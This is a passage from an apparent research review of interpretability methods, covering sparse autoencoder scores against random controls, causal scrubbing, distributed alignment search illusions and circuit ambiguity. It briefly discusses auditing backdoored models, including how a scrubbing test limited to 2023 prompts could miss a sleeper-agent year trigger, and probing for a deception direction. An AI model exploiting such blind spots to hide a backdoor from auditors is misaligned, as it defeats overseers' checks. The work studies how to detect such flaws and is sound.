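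These percentages weight rare and common directions equally. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore describe most of the activity and still miss most of the directions. This is a serious weakness in a search for a mechanism that is active only when a rare trigger appears, though it may be acceptable for a general survey of a model.

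The artificial directions were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with more realistic correlations. TopK again recovered the directions best, with an average similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on the number of active latents. The other designs averaged between 0.31 and 0.50, although they explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

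Heap and colleagues had more success with simpler artificial data. Their SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly at a suitable value of λ, but their data had only twice as many directions as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many directions as dimensions, which is closer to the ratio in SAEs for real models.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

In their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. They mainly used activations from the middle of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, and trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens. They compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random controls.

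- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so each latent responds to a random combination of inputs. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

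The table gives results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the controls scored 0.87 on interpretability (against 0.90 for trained SAEs), 0.69 on probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on editing (against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single control did that well on all three measures.

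The paper also describes the controls as matching trained SAEs, which is too strong. It tests the differences statistically in 30 comparisons across two language models. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The results do show that the differences are often small, so a good score is weak evidence of meaningful latents.

The probing result is the easiest to explain. The tester chooses the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some random latents will correlate with the concept by chance. The activations also come from a trained model, so even a random combination of them can pick up information about sentiment or topic.

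### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because a latent can learn a great deal while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction. It can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

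Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept's direction lying within reach of any latent is less than one in 10³¹⁵. This practically rules out a latent that aligns exactly with that direction, but not one that aligns strongly with it. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, a latent could still reach a similarity of about 0.3 to such a direction. The editing score was then 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the completely frozen decoder, so a small amount of learning seems to matter.

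There is evidence that ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting points early in training. After 5% of training, most of one JumpReLU SAE's directions had hardly moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. An SAE can therefore achieve good reconstruction long before training has had time to make its directions meaningful.

The interpretability result needs a similar qualification, because a latent's score depends on when it is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls have trained encoders, so their high scores do not come from random patterns of activity. The frozen encoder, which has random weights, is the stricter test of this score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. That is still a noticeable number of readable latents, but scores were lower when Korznikov and colleagues randomized the part that the score measures.

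Editing scores should also be compared with the score for making no edit. That score would be about 0.5, because it averages two parts, and making no edit would preserve every other fact but never change the target. In the later Gemma layer that Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained SAEs and soft-frozen decoders both scored 0.51, and the other two controls scored about 0.49. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE. These near-ties suggest that the trained SAEs could barely edit the facts in those layers, not that random directions are good at editing. The middle layer of Gemma is more informative, because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5 there.

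### Why the scores are at fault

Randomizing the language model tests whether a score depends on what the model learned. The results for the larger Pythia models show that the average interpretability score often does not depend on this. The entropy measurements indicate that latents from the trained and randomized models scored equally well for different reasons, so their scores do not show that the trained model's latents are artefacts.

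An average over 100 latents can also hide a few important ones. Some of the Pythia-6.9B dictionaries contain more than 180,000 latents. If one latent in a thousand represented an abstract concept relevant to safety, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 90% of the time.

Randomizing part of an SAE tests whether its score depends on the directions or patterns of activity it learned. If a partly random SAE scores nearly as well as the trained one, a high score does not establish that the trained SAE found the model's real units, though it may still have found them.

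A random control would have to reproduce the evidence for a particular latent to cast doubt on it. For the Arabic latent, the control would have to produce a latent that responds almost only to Arabic script and also helps the model predict it. Average scores from either control don't show this. Both teams limit their conclusions accordingly. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what random models contain, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

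The same reasoning weakens Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success with artificial directions does not carry over to real models. They base this on Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version. But if the scores don't show whether an SAE found the right directions, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

### Good scores with unstable latents

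Two further studies from 2026 compare the scores with the stability of the latents, but neither repeats the random controls. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and probing scores were close to the reference even with little data, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data.

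The latents were much less alike. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens had a strict one-to-one match in the reference, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. An SAE can therefore reach nearly the same probing score with almost entirely different latents.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under several conditions, two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will learn the same latents, given enough data. One condition is that all optimal solutions to the training problem contain the same latents, in any order. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different latents. Some of this disagreement may be harmless. A later study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents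 contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small groups of dimensions that do recur, so the SAEs may be dividing up the same space differently. That would still be a problem for researchers who want to treat a single latent as one of the model's concepts.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents stay active when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. They used TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and looked especially at rare latents, which were active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Raising the number of latents allowed to be active at a time from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the average rate at which rare latents stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Latents that were active at least half the time remained stable.

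The TopK cutoff appears to be the cause. Rare latents are often barely strong enough to pass it, and a small change in wording pushes them below it. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their close competitors, which raised the stability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points with little loss in reconstruction quality. They caution that some rare latents may correctly represent a particular wording, in which case those latents should switch off when the wording changes.

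### SAEs and simpler tools

One practical test of SAEs is whether they do a job better than simpler methods. Korznikov and colleagues cite two influential negative results from 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Wu and colleagues used their benchmark, AxBench, to compare ways of steering a language model (influencing what it writes) and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

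These comparisons measure usefulness, which is separate from what the random controls measure. An SAE could beat every random control and still lose to a classifier trained directly for the task, because its latents might be accurate but badly suited to that task. A partly random SAE could also be useful for sorting texts, as its probing scores suggest, without revealing any of the model's own units.

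Such tasks also usually begin with a concept that someone has named. A simple classifier needs labelled examples of the concept, just as TCAV needed example images of a hospital tag. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so it could in principle reveal a flaw that nobody had thought to look for, even if it does worse than a classifier on named concepts. But a flaw that nobody has noticed is probably rarely active. In the artificial data, the directions that SAEs missed were the rare ones, and in GPT-2, rare latents were the most likely to switch off when the wording changed.

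## Whether causal interventions avoid the same errors

A concept can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, 2026). To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher can change the activation that carries it and see whether the output changes. Alignment researchers have relied heavily on such interventions, partly because they run the model itself and so seem to avoid the problem with saliency maps. A map is a separate calculation about the model, and it may have little to do with how the model produced its output.

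Causal interventions avoid one error of saliency maps. Guided Backpropagation could produce nearly the same map after every weight in the network had changed, but the result of patching an activation depends directly on the weights. However, Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method was also an intervention, and it creates unusual images and can miss a clue when another clue is sufficient. Both problems can also occur when the intervention is made inside a network.

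### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed *Causal Scrubbing*, a strict test for claims about circuits. The researcher must state a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and what each represents. The test then replaces every activation with its value on another input wherever the hypothesis implies this should make no difference.

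Suppose a model takes three numbers and judges whether at least one of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is above 3, activation B does the same for the second, and a later activation combines them. Everything else is supposed to be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis permits these replacements:

- A can take its value from the input (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3.
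- The second and third numbers that feed into A can come from any input, because A supposedly ignores them.
- Any activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant can take its value from a random input.

The algorithm works back from the output and makes as many permitted replacements as it can at once. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. Redwood Research preferred values from other inputs to zeros because an activation may never normally be zero, and the model could then fail just because the value is strange.

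The team first tested a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They had already worked out by hand that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the sequence starts with an opening one. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. They also had an account of where each head gets its information. They scored each version of the hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Adding the account of the first two heads' inputs gave 88%, adding the third head's gave 84%, and the full hypothesis gave 72%.

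These percentages make the result look better than it is. At 72%, the scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22. A program that always gave a 26% probability of "balanced", the actual share in the data, would have had a loss of 0.573. The comparison is harsh because the original model is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, but it does show that the hypothesis left something out.

In the second test, the team examined the standard two-head account of induction. It recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. The team raised this to 86% by letting the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding information from the first layer at the current position, and treating three heads that attend to repeated tokens separately. The simple account described part of the mechanism correctly, but much of the model's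 performance depended on other parts.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later called such negative results the project's core contribution and said they led the team to abandon interpretability work. In another comment on the post, an author admitted not knowing what the percentages meant. A hypothesis that recovers 72% could be mostly right or could be missing the part that matters for safety.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass

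*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes tests on small programs whose workings the experimenters knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the experimenters tried all 24 orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a loss of about zero, and hypotheses with more wrong steps had higher losses, as they should.

In another test, a completely wrong hypothesis passed causal scrubbing. The task was to say whether two bits differ, but the program returned the first bit. The hypothesis claimed that only the second bit mattered, so the method kept the second bit and drew the first at random.

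| Input | Correct answer | Program's answer | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 in both cases, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. Scrubbing made the program worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and the changes cancelled out. This can only happen if the program makes mistakes, but the program can still be better than guessing. It also happened with a program that added numbers and was always wrong by 2, where random labels would have given an average error of 6. Comparing the errors input by input reveals the problem in the table.

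Causal scrubbing has two other weaknesses, even if the tester checks each input. It cannot tell which of two features the model uses if they always occur together in the data. It also cannot check separate steps that the hypothesis treats as one. For example, when a and b are positive, testing whether 1/a is less than 1/b gives the same answers as testing whether a is greater than b, so a hypothesis that treats the comparison as a single step fits both programs.

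The first weakness is serious for an auditor. Suppose the auditor tests Hubinger and colleagues' models, whose trigger was the year 2024, only on prompts that say 2023. No replacement changes the year, so a hypothesis that omits it can pass perfectly.

### A direction that changes the output but may not be in use

Causal scrubbing tests an existing hypothesis, but researchers also use interventions to search for where a model represents a concept. Because concepts often correspond to directions in activation space, they may patch only an activation's component along one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until patching along it changes the output as intended.

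Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can succeed along a direction the model does not seem to use. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit carries the input through to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

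The table shows what happens when the network runs on x = 1 and receives values from a run on x = 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

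Patching the first two units completely has no effect, but patching only the direction that weights them equally works as well as patching the unit that carries the signal. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. Patching along that direction raises each unit by 2, which pushes the second unit to a value it never has in normal use and changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They tried to make the model choose the wrong name by patching the information about which of the two names comes first. They searched for one direction in an MLP (a non-attention block) that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs.

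| What the team patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the residual stream, replacing one direction gives similar results to replacing the whole component. In the MLP, replacing the whole component slightly helps the model, while replacing one direction removes almost half the model's preference for the right name. Many such directions can exist because this MLP has 3,072 internal activations and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

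DAS is especially likely to find directions like this because it optimizes for the same effect that the researcher then reports as evidence. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights had similar freedom. Makelov and colleagues suggest that dormant pathways also explain why small changes to the weights of a language model's layer can rewrite a fact that does not seem to be stored there.

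### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, where two pathways cancel and a third remains. On this description, the direction between the first two units is a real pathway, and the patch reveals it by changing one of the cancelling parts without the other.

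Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also expect similar directions in almost any MLP between two communicating parts of a circuit. They find it implausible that all these MLPs contain real pathways that happen to cancel.

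Wu and colleagues applied the illusion test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides regard as carrying the signal. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. They calculate that the patch then raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify the third unit as an illusion.

But this result depends on patching along the remaining part without rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. With rescaling, a direct calculation gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because the toy network has a single output and only one direction in its hidden layer can affect it. The toy network therefore cannot show whether either version of the test works.

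Their third objection is that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right. They regard this as a failure to find anything, and report rates around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. I think the low rate is good evidence that the direction is not the model's main carrier of the information, but Makelov and colleagues do not claim it is. The objection does not explain why one direction has a large effect when the whole MLP has none. Anyone who finds a direction by search can compare its effect with that of the whole component by running just one more patch.

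### Pathways that are each sufficient

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural networks are often overdetermined, and that this is why interventions can support incompatible explanations. Its smallest example has an input X of 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B that both copy X, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. This output is max(A, B), the same function that caused problems for removal tests on inputs.

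Deleting only A or only B does not change any answer, so a researcher who deletes one node at a time could conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for a sufficient circuit could choose A alone, and whether that circuit passes depends on what happens to B. The table assumes that X is 0 and 1 equally often.

| Value given to B | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value (whole model) | 0 | 1 |
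| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Average value, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 0 or 1, equally often | 1 |

When B is set to zero, the circuit reproduces the model's output, so it is perfectly faithful in Hanna and colleagues' sense. When B takes values from random inputs instead, the circuit matches the model only three quarters of the time. The circuit and the model are the same in every row, so the faithfulness score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. In language models, the choice of corrupted prompt also affected which circuits researchers found.

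Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem when B is set to zero, because A alone and B alone are equally small and equally faithful, and swapping them leaves the model unchanged. More interventions can solve it. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. The same test on B rules out A alone, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves that if one of the candidate explanations answers every question correctly, asking more questions never enlarges the set of explanations that fit.

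Some published circuits show a milder form of this ambiguity. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turns claims about circuits into formal hypotheses, with a statistical test for each. The docstring circuit passed the test of minimality, which checks for unnecessary parts. But in two of the circuits studied, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model, so at least two circuits fit each of those behaviours about equally well. This is less troubling than the choice between A and B, since the smaller circuit may just be the larger one without its unnecessary edges.

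### Several algorithms for one network

On a network small enough for an exhaustive search, researchers can list every explanation that passes a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many circuits remained after they selected for both faithfulness and minimality. They also found more than one match when they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for the parts of the network that implemented it.

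These results depend on the tests used to accept an explanation, and fewer explanations might have passed a stricter set of interventions. The results also come from toy networks. A large language model has far more possible circuits, so there is little reason to expect the ambiguity to disappear, but nobody can list them all to check.

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and specifies an alignment, which maps each of the algorithm's variables to the place where the network represents it. The researcher then replaces a variable's value in the network with the value it takes on another input and checks whether the output is what the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called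 interchange intervention accuracy. According to Wu and colleagues, an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions performed.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, also produce explanations for random networks. These methods align a network's activations with the variables of an algorithm, and much depends on how flexible that alignment may be. Suppose it can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Suppose also that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation leads to each possible answer, which can both be true of a random network. The alignment can then assign each pair of inputs its own patched activation, chosen to give the answer that the algorithm predicts. It works as a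 lookup table, so the network need not contain the algorithm.

An alignment limited to a few directions has much less freedom, so the argument does not show that every high score is meaningless. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction suggests that this restriction may not be enough by itself. As a control, fitting the same kind of alignment to a network with random weights would show how much of a score comes from the alignment.

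### Causal relevance and causal role

A successful intervention shows that an activation is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues point out that it does not identify the activation's role. In their example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerated the region's own contribution. In language models, the effect of ablating a head can instead understate its contribution, because later components may partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs.

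A well-chosen set of interventions can distinguish between such possibilities. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in a region on each side of its brain predicts the movement. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced the region on one side, and its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether the other side helped it recover.

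An intervention on a language model shows how much a particular change to an activation alters the output on the prompts tested. Most saliency maps don't imply any such prediction, so researchers could disagree for years about whether a map was right. Interventions can also show that an explanation is wrong even when no one knows the correct one. For example, the simple account of induction recovered only 35% of performance. If an auditor claims that a direction represents an intention to deceive, a patch that makes the model more honest is evidence that changing the direction affects honesty. To support the claim about intention, the auditor would also need to predict what the direction does in other situations, including some where competing explanations predict something different, and test those predictions.

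## How far alignment researchers learned from the saliency failures

The errors researchers found in sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis often had precedents in the work on saliency maps. Alignment researchers may have learned from those precedents, borrowed the same standards from other fields, or rediscovered the problems. The evidence points to a mixture that varies from test to test.

### How long each test took to arrive

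Circuits became a separate research topic in March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*. The table pairs tests of saliency maps or attention weights with comparable tests in alignment interpretability. Earlier examples of the later test in each pair may exist, so the actual time gaps could be shorter.

| Test | Saliency maps or attention | Alignment interpretability | Gap in years |
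|---|---|---|---|
| Do small changes to the input change the explanation? | Ghorbani and colleagues, 2017 | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 9 |
| Does a model with random weights give the same result? | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 5 |
| Do other explanations fit equally well? | Jain and Wallace, 2019 | Méloux and colleagues, 2025 | 6 |
| Does the result recur in separately trained models? | Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019 | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | 1 |
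| Does the method reveal a planted flaw? | Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020 | Casper and colleagues, 2023 | 3 |

The studies in each pair are only roughly alike. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to an image, while Huang and colleagues used ordinary paraphrases. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points, while Olah and colleagues reported finding curve-detecting neurons in several different image networks and called this evidence anecdotal.

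The gaps also make alignment researchers look slower than they were, because some of the methods were new. Bricken and colleagues included a random control in the paper that presented their sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with the results of actual patching in 2023, soon after Nanda had proposed the method. Gradient maps of deep image networks, by contrast, had existed for nearly five years when Adebayo and colleagues tested them on networks with random weights.

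The record after 2023 is weaker. Researchers trained SAEs on much larger models than Bricken and colleagues had used, and often judged the SAEs by automated interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues published their comparison of those scores with scores for randomized models only in 2025.

### Olah's break with saliency maps

Chris Olah, who led the early work on circuits, had doubts about attribution seven months before the randomization tests came out. In March 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that recent work suggested many attribution methods were unreliable, citing Kindermans and colleagues' paper on shifted inputs. They also asked whether the whole idea of attribution might be flawed, since an output can depend on inputs acting jointly.

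"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" still used attribution, but between hidden layers. It argued that a single pixel is a poor unit because its meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness. Instead, it measured how much a detector for floppy ears, for example, contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever". The score was the detector's activation times the gradient, a formula that attribution patching later built on.

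*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* defends this choice partly on the grounds that the network is close to linear between neighbouring layers, so different ways of dividing the credit nearly agree. For layers further apart, it relies on the experience of Olah's team, who had found attribution to high-level features more consistent than attribution to pixels. They offered no random control for this claim. They had also altered the backward pass to remove noise from their pictures, spreading the gradient over several inputs where the network passes on only the largest. Guided Backpropagation also alters the backward pass, and it soon failed the randomization tests. Olah's alteration is different and might have passed, but a control would have settled the question.

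*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", credits Olah with coining it and quotes two statements he made in 2024. Olah said that many of his colleagues at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, had been deeply sceptical of saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade such people that he was doing something different.

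These statements are the best evidence of influence because they come from Olah himself and mention saliency maps explicitly. But he made them about six years after the events, and they explain a name and a research goal. A researcher can distance a new method from saliency maps without adopting the tests that discredited them.

*Zoom In* better shows what evidence Olah and his team expected of themselves. They offer seven arguments that certain neurons in an image network detect curves.

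- Images that they optimized to activate the neurons contain curves.
- Photographs that strongly activate the neurons contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves activate the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
- When they rotate an image, one neuron gradually stops responding and the neuron for the next angle takes over.
- The weights leading into the neurons spell out a procedure for detecting curves.
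- Later neurons use the output to detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- When the team set all the weights by hand according to this account, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

These checks don't include a test on a random network, but three of the arguments depend directly on the learned weights and would fail if the weights were random. Most saliency maps came with no such guarantee. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else.

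### People and papers that could have carried the lesson

The two groups knew each other. Justin Gilmer, second author on the randomization paper, stood in as editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Martin Wattenberg, who developed the concept-testing method TCAV with Gilmer and Been Kim, commented on that article and on *Zoom In*. Kim also co-wrote the randomization paper and the paper on shifted inputs. Olah's team could easily have heard about the tests through these contacts, but the acknowledgements do not record what anyone advised. *Zoom In* quotes Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the randomization paper, only on the field's lack of good definitions.

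In October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos of Facebook AI Research argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers had allowed the saliency errors to happen by trusting appealing pictures, seldom stating hypotheses that could turn out false, and too rarely measuring results or testing them on people. They criticized research on single neurons, including Olah's, for the same faults. They thanked Kim for her comments on the paper.

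One of their examples is a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative, which Radford and colleagues found in a language model in 2017. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019, the network's ability to recognise sentiment hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty for neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks worked without such neurons and sometimes performed better. The fact that a neuron responds selectively to one kind of input is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on it.

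Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating competing predictions in advance. If single neurons matter, then removing neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the more selective the neuron, the larger the drop should be. If the network spreads the information over many neurons, then removing a direction that combines them should reduce accuracy more.

Their criticism is only partly fair to *Zoom In*, which they group with work that relies on pictures or other qualitative evidence. Olah and colleagues had already proposed that features are directions, and said that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Still, a critique published within seven months of the essay warned circuit researchers that their work might fail in the same ways saliency maps had.

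Other audiences heard the warning too. Morcos (2021) taught both randomization tests in a talk with the same title as the paper, and by about 2021 commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, were sharing the original study. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works, mainly on methods for studying the inside of networks. Casper, a co-author, presented the failures of saliency maps to LessWrong readers in *EIS IV* (2023), along with his team's test on planted triggers. Anyone who joined the field after that therefore has little excuse for not knowing about these failures.

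Researchers who continued to work on image explanations used the tests more routinely. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) cites Adebayo and colleagues and reports that all the methods it compares pass on a small network with fully random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the layer-by-layer version, finds that its maps change, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. Passing the test does not establish that.

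### Separate venues and vocabularies

When Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability", interpretability in image research mostly meant saliency maps, so studying circuits was a departure. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying neurons, attention heads and internal representations, and had held an interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that circuit researchers moved to language models in 2021 without engaging with this community, although the two groups had similar goals.

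Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, drawn by the idea that understanding language models could reduce an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. The language model reading lists in popular guides to the field started with work from 2021 or 2022, so they left out the 2019 dispute about attention.

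Activation patching is an example of earlier work being overlooked. Nanda's widely read guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. NLP researchers complained about such omissions on social media, and one joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into model behaviour.

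Saphra and Wiegreffe both came from the older community, and some of their evidence consists of complaints by its members. They also note that circuit researchers still present attention patterns as explanations, but more often confirm them with interventions. The divide they describe mainly separated alignment researchers from work on language. It helps explain why alignment researchers overlooked earlier studies of attention and probing, but not a failure to use the randomization tests, which came from Olah's own former field and workplace.

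Mechanistic interpretability no longer contrasts with saliency maps as it originally did. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that gradient-based attribution has returned as one of the field's tools, in the form of attribution patching. Researchers who saw their field as the alternative to saliency maps may have been less likely to ask whether the old objections applied to it, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

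### Other possible origins of the same standards

Olah and colleagues credit neuroscience. They write that their arguments about curve detectors seem to meet its standards of evidence, and that several of their methods are classics of vision research. They thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as a stimulus varies. Their essay later included tests with artificial and rotated curves.

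Random controls may also have come from NLP, where researchers had long trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that studies in 2018 and 2019 found that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which the experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label and checks whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it can, its success on the real task may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn and be weak evidence about the model.

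The problem with SAEs is more like this one than like the problem with saliency maps. An SAE is also a second network trained on a model's activations, and it can also score well because of its own flexibility. Leavitt and Morcos point to a still more general source, the null hypothesis of statistics. Any researcher who asks what result to expect by chance might think of randomizing the model.

The design of the later controls doesn't show whether they came from the saliency work. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps, while Bricken and colleagues trained a new SAE on the randomized model. The reasoning is the same, but the procedures differ enough that Bricken and colleagues could have arrived at theirs independently.

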